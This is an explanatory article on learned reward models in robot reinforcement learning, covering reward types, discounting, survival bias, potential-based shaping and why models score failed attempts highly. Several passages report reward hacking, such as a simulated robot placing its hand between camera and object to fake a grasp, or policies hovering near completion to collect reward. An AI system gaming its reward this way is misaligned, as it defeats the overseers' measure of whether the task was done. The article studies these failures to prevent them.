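# Learned robot rewards that look informative but produce poor policies

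## What is a learned reward model, and when does its signal mislead a robot?

A learned reward model is a neural network that scores how well a robot is carrying out a task, usually from camera images and a written instruction. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, where a robot attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. The scores replace a person watching every attempt or a formula written by an engineer. But they are only estimates, and training pushes the robot toward whatever raises them. In recent experiments, robots have learned to handle the wrong object while their scores went up.

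### One task from start to finish

Suppose a robot arm is given the instruction "open the middle drawer". The policy is the program that controls the arm. At each time step, it receives an observation, such as the current camera images, and outputs an action, such as a small motion of the gripper. A rollout is one recorded attempt, from the first observation to the last.

The reward is a number attached to the steps of the rollout. The simplest choice for a drawer is 1 if the robot gets it open and 0 otherwise. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (Jiang, Marangola and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. Someone still has to define "open". *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires at least 54 mm in its simulated drawer task, which a simulator can measure exactly. Such a measurement, or a person's verdict on a real robot, gives the true outcome, meaning whether the robot did the task, regardless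 of the score a reward model gives the video.

The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, it is

$$g(\tau; R) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $\tau$ is the rollout, $R$ the reward function, $s_t$ and $a_t$ the state and the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a drawer that opens at step 50 brings a return of about 0.61, and one that opens at step 100 brings about 0.37, so discounting favors getting there sooner. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. That means the average over many rollouts, since the starting position and the policy's own choices vary from one attempt to the next.

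A rollout's true return is the total of the reward that defines the task, while its learned return is the total of the reward model's scores. A reward model may give credit at every step, such as for each centimeter a drawer has moved, in which case the learned return also depends on the length of the rollout and the sign of the scores.

### Why robotics turned to learned rewards

A reward for a drawer task is easy to write in a simulator because the software tracks the drawer's position. Most tasks are harder to put into a formula. For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), staff spent two hours writing a reward for a simulated backflip, combining four quantities such as height and backward rotation. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than one trained on human judgments. Real robots also lack the simulator's readout of object positions, and *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and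 colleagues, 2026) describes the hand-crafted rewards used for them as brittle products of long trial and error.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in full. They instead collected a small number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and let the model score the rest. Training a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 judgments and under an hour of a person's time, compared with roughly 70 hours of simulated practice.

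The plain success signal has a different weakness. It comes rarely and carries little information. A failed attempt scores 0 whether the gripper reached the handle, never moved toward it, or pulled the drawer halfway open and pushed it shut again. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason for rewards that track progress, and the problem grows with the length of the task.

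Lee and colleagues trained reward models to predict either success or progress on three simulated manipulation tasks, then used each model to improve the same kind of policy. The learned progress rewards did nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, while the learned success reward did clearly worse. Since the true success signal worked fine, sparseness alone can't explain the gap. A yes-or-no reward seems to be harder to learn well enough for training than a graded one.

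*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behavior and found that a high score becomes less informative about the task as judgments are made earlier, more often and with fewer resources.

### The main kinds of reward model

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, count 114 reward models for robots and stress that outputs of the same form can mean quite different things. A score of 0.8 might be the probability that a drawer is open, an estimate that 80% of the task is done, or a measure of how well an image matches a sentence.

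| Kind | Typical input | Output | What a high value means for the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success detector | Last image or whole video, instruction | Yes or no, or a probability | The drawer is open |
| Progress score | Video so far, instruction | 0 to 1 at each moment | Most of the job is done |
| Image-text similarity | One image, a sentence | Degree of match | The image fits the sentence |
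| Model trained on pairwise preferences | A short clip or a video | A number on an arbitrary scale | People would tend to choose this attempt over others |
| Whole-episode score | Complete video, instruction | A grade, such as 1 to 5 | The attempt as a whole went well |

A success detector learns from examples of finished and failed attempts. It can reject only the kinds of failure those examples cover, so a detector trained without any attempts on the wrong drawer may well accept one as a success.

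Progress scores usually come from successful demonstrations, with elapsed time used as the measure of progress. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) labels frame $t$ of a $T$-frame demonstration with the value $t/T$. If the task is to move a drawer, the label halfway through the video is 0.5 whether or not the drawer has moved. The paper's model, also named Robometer, builds on a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images and text. It predicts progress and the probability of success for each frame and, given two videos, which one does the task better. Some related models instead estimate the change in progress between a "before" and an "after" image, and their users add up the changes.

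A reward based on image-text similarity needs no robot data. A network such as CLIP, which measures how well images and captions match, compares the current camera image with a sentence like "the drawer is open". Zhang and colleagues regard the resulting score as a rough semantic hint, and engineers often have to rescale or threshold it before it works as a reward.

Preference models go back to the method of Christiano and colleagues, who showed people two clips of one to two seconds each and asked which was better. They fitted a reward $\hat r$ so that the predicted chance of choosing clip 1 over clip 2,

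$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)},$$

matched the choices people made. Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step $t$ of each clip. If one clip's rewards add up to 1 more than the other's, the predicted chance is 73%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every step changes nothing for clips of equal length. The human choices leave the zero point of the reward open, and Christiano and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the average to zero.

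Lee and colleagues chose five grades for the whole-episode score because people can assign them more consistently than a continuous percentage, and their simulated robots learned about as fast from either.

### Where the scores go

In online training, the robot acts, the reward model scores the new rollouts, and the algorithm updates the policy, repeatedly. Liang and colleagues used Robometer this way on a real arm. Success on a simple task rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. The model's success output also determined when each attempt ended.

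In offline training, the robot learns from a fixed set of recordings, often a mix of good and clumsy ones, and collects no new data. The reward model's scores indicate which stretches of behavior are worth copying.

A reward model can also choose among candidate actions after training. The policy proposes several short action sequences, the model scores the expected result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, formulate both this selection and online training as maximizing the same reward, with selection searching over candidate actions and training searching over the policy's parameters.

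Filtering data is the least demanding use of a learned reward model. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to pick 100 relevant segments from unlabeled recordings, then trained a policy to imitate them.

Some of these uses need more accurate scores than others. Picking the best of ten existing videos requires only that the best one score highest. Online training keeps producing new behavior that the reward model's developers never tested it on, and favors whatever scores highest, including behavior the model scores too highly by mistake. In their survey, Liang and colleagues conclude that rewards need higher fidelity under stronger optimization pressure. Of the 27 models they tested, the strongest were good enough for selection and filtering, but none met their requirements for step-by-step training rewards.

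### What makes a signal misleading

A reward signal is misleading when its scores are positive and vary plausibly over the rollout, but the policy that maximizes them does not do the task. Suppose a robot that is supposed to wipe away a stain sweeps a rag across the table and leaves the stain there. Liang and colleagues point out in their survey that a score that follows motion or elapsed time still rises. Tian and colleagues found this problem in a real video of a robot pouring nuts onto a plate. Some of the nuts spilled outside the plate, but two of the three reward models they tested kept giving higher scores.

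A false positive is high reward for behavior that does not do the task, and a false negative is low reward for behavior that does. These errors make a reward misleading in the sense above only if they change which policy scores highest. Doubling every reward, for instance, does not change which policy is best.

Whether a learned reward misleads a robot also depends on the environment. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. For a robot opening drawers, A could be the middle drawer open, B all drawers shut, and C the upper drawer open. As long as the middle drawer can open, the flawed reward trains a good policy. If that drawer jams, the same reward leads the robot to open the upper one, even though the user would prefer all the drawers shut.

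In the best-known early case, from 2017 work on human preferences, people compared clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. OpenAI reported this behavior when it announced the method, and said it had fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

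The problem in that case was the evaluators' view of the scene. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still have given the fake grasp a high score, and more labels from the same camera angle would probably have made the problem worse. The same weakness persists without human evaluators. In the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, over a third of the single-camera views gave partial or insufficient evidence to judge the task, and none of the 27 models had a way to report that a view showed too little.

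Raising the learned reward without doing the intended task, as the grasping robot did, is called reward hacking. Later work found a related problem that doesn't depend on a visual trick. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), noise in the stated preferences left the reward model's test accuracy high, but the performance of the resulting policies fell sharply. The model matched the true reward on the behavior it had learned from but failed on the behavior that training later produced. This difference between the two sets of behavior is called distribution shift. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed that a reward can look sound because a good policy was trained alongside it, yet fail to train a new policy from scratch.

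### Other reasons a policy turns out badly

When a robot fails to open a drawer, its learned reward may still be good. Three other problems could explain the failure, and each needs a different fix.

A reward may carry no signal. If good and bad attempts all score 3 out of 5, the scores give the learning algorithm no basis for favoring the good ones. Rewards that miss some of the differences are common. Liang and colleagues checked the RoboReward model's scores second by second at moments when the state of the task had changed, and the score stayed the same about three quarters of the time, because five grades are too coarse to register most changes. This makes the model a poor source of step-by-step feedback, though its final grades worked well for filtering whole attempts.

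A training algorithm may fail to maximize a good reward. Gleave and colleagues warn that anyone who judges the reward by the resulting policy will then wrongly blame the reward. In *Where Success Breaks* (2026), training on a binary success reward did not converge reliably, even though the experimenters wanted success. This example is borderline because that reward scores a barely successful attempt the same as an efficient one, and training with a richer reward was faster.

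The robot may also explore too little to produce the behavior that deserves a high reward. *Venture* (2026) addresses tasks on which the starting policy never or almost never succeeds, so exploration must produce a first success before a success reward can reinforce anything. Training can worsen this problem by narrowing what the robot tries. In *ExToken* (2026), rollouts grew steadily more alike during reinforcement learning, while performance leveled off early. A correct reward that the robot has never earned looks the same on the training curve as a reward with no signal. Scoring a human demonstration of the task distinguishes the two, because the correct reward will be higher for the demonstration than for the failures.

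Jiang and colleagues describe a case of poor exploration that could easily be mistaken for reward hacking. Told to close a microwave, their robot grasped a mug, carried it toward the microwave and stalled without touching the door, much as it would have begun a similar task from its earlier training. The reward was correct throughout, giving 1 for a closed door and 0 for anything else. At first, random variation in the robot's actions mostly led to the same behavior. Changing the instruction to "push on the microwave door until it shuts" produced successes without changing the policy's parameters, and reinforcement learning then built on them to reach near-perfect success in training. Rollouts of the policy before reinforcement learning would not have revealed the cause, which is why experimenters who suspect the reward is at fault repeat the training with the true reward in its place.

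## Why can a reward that is positive at every step discourage finishing?

Suppose a robot earns its progress score at every time step, and the episode (one attempt, from reset to reset) ends as soon as the drawer is open. Opening the drawer then stops the reward. If the robot holds the drawer slightly short of open, it keeps earning almost the full score at each step until time runs out. Because the return adds up these scores, the policy with the highest return never finishes, even if every score is accurate.

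### What a constant does to the return

Adding the same constant $c$ to the reward at every step changes the undiscounted return of a $T$-step episode by $cT$. If all episodes have the same length, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so shifting a reward's range from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 doesn't change which behavior it favors. But when success ends the episode, the robot can change $T$, so a positive $c$ favors longer episodes and a negative $c$ favors shorter ones.

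If episodes are limited to 200 steps, two policies' scores might both rise steadily for the first 50. One policy reaches a score of 1 and its episode ends, while the other reaches 0.95 and stays there until the limit.

| Behavior | Steps | Sum of progress scores | Sum with a cost of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1, episode ends | 50 | 25.5 | −24.5 |
| Rises to 0.95, then hovers | 200 | about 167 | about −33 |

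Without the penalty, hovering earns more than six times as much reward as finishing. A discount factor of 0.99 narrows the gap, but hovering still earns a total of about 62, compared with about 18 for finishing.

With a cost of 1 per step, each step spent hovering brings −0.05, so finishing scores higher than hovering. The cost has to exceed about 0.94 per step in this example, and at 0.5 hovering would still score far higher. The cost also doesn't help if the reward model mistakenly gives the almost-open drawer a full 1, because hovering then loses nothing and ties with finishing at −24.5.

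Another remedy is to run every episode to step 200, even if the robot finishes early. A robot that finishes at step 50 then sits in front of the open drawer and earns 1 per step, for a total of 175.5, compared with about 167 for a robot that never finishes. The margin of about 9 is the same as with the per-step penalty, and all the rewards are positive. But on a real robot, the 150 idle steps take time.

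### Costs per step on a real arm

Liang and colleagues used a penalty of this size when they trained a real arm with Robometer. The base reward was −1 at each step before success and 0 at success, and they added the progress score to it. The total reward could therefore be positive only at success.

For a task with two stages, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, they set the base reward to −2 per step in the first stage and −1 in the second. The best possible step in the first stage then receives −1, the same as the worst step in the second. They write that this design always encourages the policy to advance.

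That is true of each step, but it can fail over a whole episode because advancing also restarts the 200-step limit. A robot that reaches a progress score of 0.95 in the first stage and hovers there until the limit receives a total reward of about −233. One that completes the first stage in 50 steps and then makes no progress on the lid receives about −275. Hovering therefore scores higher if the learning algorithm assumes that no more negative rewards follow a timeout. Advancing scores higher once the robot's progress score in the second stage averages about 0.2, which may be why the problem didn't stop the real arm from learning to advance.

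A larger danger is that any ending stops the per-step penalty, even if the robot has failed. In the single-stage task, an attempt ended when Robometer's estimated probability of success passed 0.6. Suppose some wrong behavior raised the progress score to 0.9 in 10 steps and triggered that detector. With a penalty of 1 per step, the total reward would be about −5, much better than the −24.5 for opening the drawer in 50 steps. The penalty thus makes training more sensitive to errors in whatever ends the episode.

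### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

Both problems were familiar from adversarial imitation learning, a family of methods in which the reward comes from a network called a discriminator. The discriminator looks at a state $s$ and an action $a$ and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that they came from an expert's demonstration and not from the policy in training. The policy earns more for steps that look like the expert's. Two formulas for turning $D$ into a reward are common:

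$$r_+ = -\log(1 - D), \qquad r_- = \log D.$$

Both rewards increase with $D$, so they rank steps in the same order, from least to most expert-like. But $r_+$ is never negative and $r_-$ is never positive. At $D = 0.5$, where the discriminator rates a step as equally likely to come from the expert or the policy, they are about 0.69 and −0.69.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced a bias in each formula to the same hidden assumption, that everything after an episode ends is worth 0. With $r_+$, ending the episode gives up positive rewards, so the policy tends to prolong it, which is called survival bias. With $r_-$, ending the episode avoids further penalties, so the policy tends to stop early, which later work calls termination bias.

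Their example of survival bias has only three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The step back never appears in the demonstrations, so a well-trained discriminator gives it a reward near 0. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of each policy's steps, so $D = 1/2$ and the reward is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the looping policy's, so $D = 2/3$ and the reward is 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the looping policy earns about 2.44 and the expert about 1.78, even though the discriminator's output is reasonable at every step.

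A more general calculation appears in work by Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They assumed a perfect discriminator that gives $R$ for the expert's action and 0 for any other. One step from the goal, the policy can finish and earn $R$, or it can alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. The alternation is worth

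$$\gamma R + \gamma^3 R + \gamma^5 R + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} R,$$

which is at least $R$ whenever $\gamma$ is 0.618 or more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, looping is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing.

Kostrikov and colleagues repaired the bias by giving the time after the end a learned value. They treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state $s_a$, a state that the robot can never leave, and let the discriminator assign a reward to that state too. The return from the last real step onward is then that step's own reward plus

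$$\gamma\, r(s_a) + \gamma^2 r(s_a) + \gamma^3 r(s_a) + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r(s_a).$$

In the code, an extra input to the discriminator marks whether a state is absorbing. If the demonstrations end by reaching the goal, the discriminator learns that the absorbing state is typical of the expert, so the learned reward favors finishing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward for that state is multiplied by 99. Training was much less stable with the closed formula on the right than when the algorithm learned the value step by step.

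Jena and colleagues argue that this large weight is also the repair's weakness. All endings lead to the same absorbing state, so a bad ending can inherit the value of a good one. In one of their simulated grid worlds, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In the worlds with such wrong endings, both *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* and the negative reward $r_-$ produced poor policies. A robot told to open the middle drawer has the same problem if a detector ends the episode when any drawer opens.

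They proposed a neutral reward, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is positive for steps that look expert and negative for the rest. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier method, already used this formula. If a perfect discriminator makes these rewards $R$ and $-R$, the penalty for each wrong action in a loop outweighs the discounted reward for the right action that follows, so finishing gives a higher return than looping at every discount factor. Finishing also gives a higher return than ending the episode early through a wrong action. In their grid worlds, the neutral reward did about as well as existing methods when only success ended the episode, and much better when failures could end it too.

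Early in training, though, a real discriminator is far from perfect. It easily identifies the early policy's steps, so nearly all the neutral rewards are negative at first, and Kostrikov and colleagues had already observed that policies respond by ending the episode. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) shows how much this can matter by comparing eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks, with five demonstrations per task. The table gives normalized returns for four of the formulas, and values near 1 mean that the imitation succeeded.

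| Reward | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$, never negative | 1.10 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| $\log D$, never positive | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Neutral | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| $e^D$, always at least 1 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.70 |

HalfCheetah and Reacher always run for a fixed number of steps, while the other four tasks end when the robot falls. All four formulas work on the fixed-length tasks. On the others, the reward's sign strongly affects the result, much as expected from the $cT$ argument, although the formulas also differ in shape, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a constant. The formula in the last row is positive but still fails. Wang suspects that it hurts early learning by giving every step a reward of at least 1, even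 steps that look nothing like the expert's.

Survival bias happens to help a walking robot because staying upright is most of its task. It usually hurts in manipulation, so these results are not a reason to use positive rewards for a drawer task.

A helpful bias can also make a worthless reward look good. Jena and colleagues fixed $D$ at 0.5, so the reward was a constant −0.69 per step and carried no information about the expert. The policy still learned the task in their simpler grid worlds, where reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode. Kostrikov and colleagues similarly argue that when rewards are positive and the task favors survival, success is weak evidence of the learned reward's quality.

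### Potential-based shaping

To choose the right constant, the designer must know in advance whether the task favors long or short episodes. Potential-based shaping avoids this choice by starting from a reward that defines the task, such as 1 for success, and adding guidance terms that cancel out over the episode.

This problem is older than learned rewards. Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding toward a goal but not penalized for riding away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point. In a simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal makes one step forward and one step back worth +1 in total, so moving back and forth forever earns more than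 reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back removes this incentive.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this cure into a theorem in 1999. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. For a robot, the potential could be the progress score. On each step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, add

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the task reward. Over two steps, the discounted additions are $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the middle potential drops out. Over $T$ steps, everything between the first and last state cancels in the same way:

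$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The robot can't influence the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$. If the episode never ends and $\Phi$ stays bounded, the other term shrinks to zero. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), the shaped and original returns then differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy is the same under both in any environment.

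Klassen's slides give the proof one action at a time. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ gives the corresponding optimal value in the shaped problem. The subtraction is the same for every action available in $s$, so their ranking doesn't change. The identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task. The shaped problem would be easy to learn if the potential $\Phi(s)$ equaled the best return obtainable from $s$, so a progress score is useful to the extent that it approximates that return.

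*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that, apart from rescaling the reward and shifting it by a constant, the potential form is the only bonus based on single steps that preserves the best policy in every environment. The paper also notes that individual steps around a loop can bring positive shaping rewards, although a loop is often said to bring none. These rewards can't raise the total, so a log full of them is no evidence that the robot is making progress.

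### Why the last state needs zero potential

Robot episodes do end, and then the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ stays in the return. Suppose the discount factor is 0.98, the starting potential is 0, and success brings a task reward of 1. One policy opens the drawer at step 60. Another ends the episode at step 10 by jamming the drawer in a position that the model scores at 0.9. The task reward alone gives a return of 0.30 for success and 0 for the jam. With shaping, the leftover term adds 0.30 to the success and 0.74 to the jam. Jamming the drawer is then the better policy, with a return of 0.74 compared with 0.60 for opening it.

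Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed setting the potential of every terminal state to zero, for success and failure alike. The last step then adds $-\Phi(s_{T-1})$ to any task reward, which cancels the credit the robot has built up. In the example, the return is then 0 for the jam and 0.30 for the success. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the rule similarly, noting that each step normally subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential.

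This also explains why adding a constant reward can change the optimal policy. A constant potential $\phi$ adds $(\gamma-1)\phi$ to every step, so a constant reward $c$ is equivalent to a constant potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$. This is harmless in a task that never ends, but in a task that does end, the rule requires the terminal state to have zero potential, so a nonzero potential can't be the same in every state.

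Under correct shaping, a robot that hovers receives a negative reward at every step. With a potential of 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.98, that reward is $-0.02 \times 0.95 = -0.019$. If the robot hovers forever, these rewards have a discounted sum of −0.95, which exactly cancels the credit it earned by getting there.

Zero terminal potential also has a drawback. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only the goal carries a task reward, all attempts that miss the goal end up with the same return. An attempt that pulls a drawer halfway and one that never touches it both return $-\Phi(s_0)$. An algorithm that assigns credit step by step can still use the shaping, but one that compares only the total returns of whole attempts learns nothing from it. The paper therefore keeps nonzero terminal potentials, giving up the guarantee in exchange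 for faster learning.

### The "semantic trap" of plain progress differences

Rewarding only the change in progress, $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, leaves out both the discount factor and the task reward. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robo-Dopamine* that this leads to a "semantic trap", in which the robot reaches a high-progress state and stays there without completing the task.

Their derivation writes out the discounted return and collects the terms that belong to each state. State $s_t$ appears once as an "after" state with weight $\gamma^{t-1}$ and once as a "before" state with weight $-\gamma^t$. Its net weight is $w_t = (1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$, so for an episode of $T$ steps

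$$G_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} w_t\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T).$$

Tan and colleagues then let $T$ go to infinity, so the last term vanishes and leaves a discounted sum of progress values to maximize. They conclude that the objective has shifted from changing the progress value to accumulating it, and that the robot will stagnate in a good state to collect rewards at each step.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A robot that hovers at 0.95 receives $0.95 - 0.95 = 0$ per step. The weights in the infinite sum add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of future progress minus the starting value. If completion scores 1 and the finished state persists, moving from 0.95 to 1 raises that average. If completion ends the episode, the return still includes the term $\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T)$, which equals the contribution of staying at $\Phi(s_T)$ forever.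 In both cases, finishing yields a higher return than hovering when the two policies are equally fast and completion has the highest score.

As the weighted average shows, plain differences count early progress more than late progress, so a fast dead end can earn more than a slow success. With a discount factor of 0.98, a dead end that rises steadily to 0.9 in 10 steps earns about 0.82, while a success that rises steadily to 1 in 60 steps earns about 0.59. With 0.995, the value Liang and colleagues used on their arm, the dead end still earns slightly more (0.88 versus 0.87), but with 0.999 the success earns more.

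The reward can also discourage finishing when the last step is risky. Tan and colleagues describe a robot that prefers a safe state to a risky completion. Suppose the robot holds a plug at the socket with a score of 0.95. Pushing either completes the task or drops the plug out of reach, where the score is 0.3. Ignoring the discount, the push raises the score by 0.05 if it works and lowers it by 0.65 if it fails, so it is worth trying only if the chance of success is above about 93%. Under a plain success reward, any chance of success would be worth taking. The robot also has reason to stop short if the model scores the finished state below the almost-finished one, for instance because the gripper blocks the camera during the final push.

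The experimental evidence for the trap is one ablation on three real-robot tasks. The average success rate was 85.0% with the full method and 41.3% without the potential-based form, where the robots stalled in states that were nearly good enough. It is less clear why they stalled. If the weaker version used the plain difference as the paper defines it, it also lacked the full method's reward of 1 for completion. In the plug example, adding that reward to the plain difference would by itself lower the required chance of success from 93% to about 38%. A run with the completion reward and undiscounted differences would separate the two explanations.

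### Shaping in current robot systems

The full *Robo-Dopamine* reward is $r_{\text{gold}} + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, where $\Phi$ comes from a learned progress model. In simulation, its effect appears to match the theorem's prediction. Across ten tasks, training reached 81.0% success with the shaped reward and 79.9% with a sparse success reward, but the shaped version needed only 395 rollouts, instead of 560, to approach its final success rate. On real robots the gap was much wider, with 95.2% success for the shaped reward and 68.0% for the sparse one. That comparison also changed the learning algorithm, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from shaping.

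The paper's proof covers episodes that run forever. If attempts stop at a time limit and the learner treats that limit as the end of the episode, the leftover potential counts toward the total reward again. After 240 steps with a discount factor of 0.995, a robot stuck at a potential of 0.9 would still keep about 0.27 in discounted reward.

A more serious limitation concerns $r_{\text{gold}}$. To avoid having a person watch the robot, Tan and colleagues count the task as complete when the progress model's score reaches 0.95. The theorem then guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy for reaching 0.95, whether or not the plug is in the socket. If a near miss reaches that score, it counts as a success in training, and no choice of potential can correct the error.

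In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) combine the same shaping term with a separate environment reward for completion. They set the potential of absorbing terminal states to zero and freeze the progress model before policy training, so the potential of a given observation doesn't change during training. Across 40 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, average success was about 18 percentage points higher than with the environment reward alone. On three real insertion tasks, success after 30 minutes of training was 60.0%, compared with 23.3% for the sparse reward.

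The benefit depended heavily on the progress model. Nie and colleagues also tried Robometer's scores in the same training setup. Average success rose from 47.4% to 60.6% on one group of ten LIBERO tasks but fell from 66.4% to 56.4% on another, where robots learned more from the success signal alone. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the best policy that unlimited training could find. These policies had 200,000 training steps, and in that time a progress score that rises at the wrong moments leads the robot to practice the wrong behavior.

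## Why do reward models give high scores to failed attempts?

A failed attempt at opening a drawer can look much like a successful one. In both, the gripper reaches the handle, closes and moves back, and only the drawer's position shows whether the fingers slipped. To score the failed attempt lower, a reward model has to respond to the drawer's position rather than the shared motion. Its training labels, the form of its output, how it handles the instruction and the camera's view can each prevent this.

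### Labels that measure elapsed time

Like Robometer, the 2025 reward model ReWiND learns progress from the elapsed-time labels $t/T$. In the notation of Tian and colleagues, its training minimizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\left(r_t - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \left(r_t^-\right)^2\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the score for frame $t$ of a demonstration and $r_t^-$ is the score for frame $t$ of an artificial failure. The first term is smallest when the score for a view equals the average label of all the demonstration frames that look like it. The score is therefore an estimate of how late such a view tends to occur in a successful demonstration. It says nothing about how likely the current attempt is to succeed.

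Suppose every demonstration lasts 100 frames. The open gripper approaches until frame 40, which is labeled 0.4, then closes on the handle and pulls until frame 100, which is labeled 1. The drawer is closed only in frames labeled 0.4 or lower, and the closed gripper is 20 cm in front of the cabinet only in frames labeled close to 1. If the fingers slip off the handle and the arm completes its pull anyway, the image shows a closed drawer and a closed gripper 20 cm away from the cabinet. No demonstration contains that combination, so the labels don't determine its score. A network that relies on the gripper would score the image close to 1, and it would fit the demonstrations just as well as a network that relies on the drawer and gives the image at most 0.4.

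The second term in the formula is meant to help with this by pushing the scores of artificial failures toward 0. ReWiND creates these failures by altering successful recordings, which produces only some kinds of failure. For example, a drawer-opening video played backward shows a hand smoothly closing the drawer, but never fingers slipping off the handle. Tian and colleagues argue that such examples can't replace the failures a policy produces when it reacts to its own mistakes.

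Recordings of real failures are scarce. Collecting them takes robot time and can damage hardware, and dataset builders usually filter failures out because most robot policies learn by imitation. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot recordings, consists of demonstrations. Lee and colleagues used recordings from it to train their RoboReward models and gave every original recording the top grade of 5. They had to create lower-graded examples by pairing the videos with instructions the robot had not carried out or by cutting the videos short.

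Removing these artificial failures from the training data raised the smaller model's average error from 0.845 to 1.450 grades. This probably overstates the effect, because the test set contains artificial failures made in the same way. On the real policy attempts in the test set, the error hardly changed (0.806 with the artificial failures and 0.797 without). Both versions were trained on real failures of that kind.

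### Different outcomes with the same progress score

It isn't obvious how to label failures when adding them to the training data. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dream2Reward* that a spilled drink or an object pushed out of reach doesn't correspond to any stage of a successful attempt. Even when a failure resembles a late stage, a single number may not be enough to describe it.

A robot sliding a cup toward a coaster might receive a progress score based on the distance between them. In one attempt, the cup is 5 cm short of the coaster and still moving toward it. In another, the cup has slid 5 cm past the coaster and is heading for the edge of the table. If the score depends only on distance, it is the same at both moments.

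*Dream2Reward* states this as a proposition. If two continuations of the same stretch of video, one leading toward success and one failing, end in images with the same progress score, any reward computed from that score alone must treat them equally. A reward that compares the change in the scene with the change expected in a successful attempt can distinguish them. It is higher for the successful continuation if the direction of its change matches the expected change better and the size of the change matches equally well in both cases.

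Rewarding the increase in progress doesn't avoid the problem. Both continuations have the same score after the change, and they also have the same score before it because they start from the same video. Potential-based shaping uses only these two scores, so it gives both continuations the same bonus.

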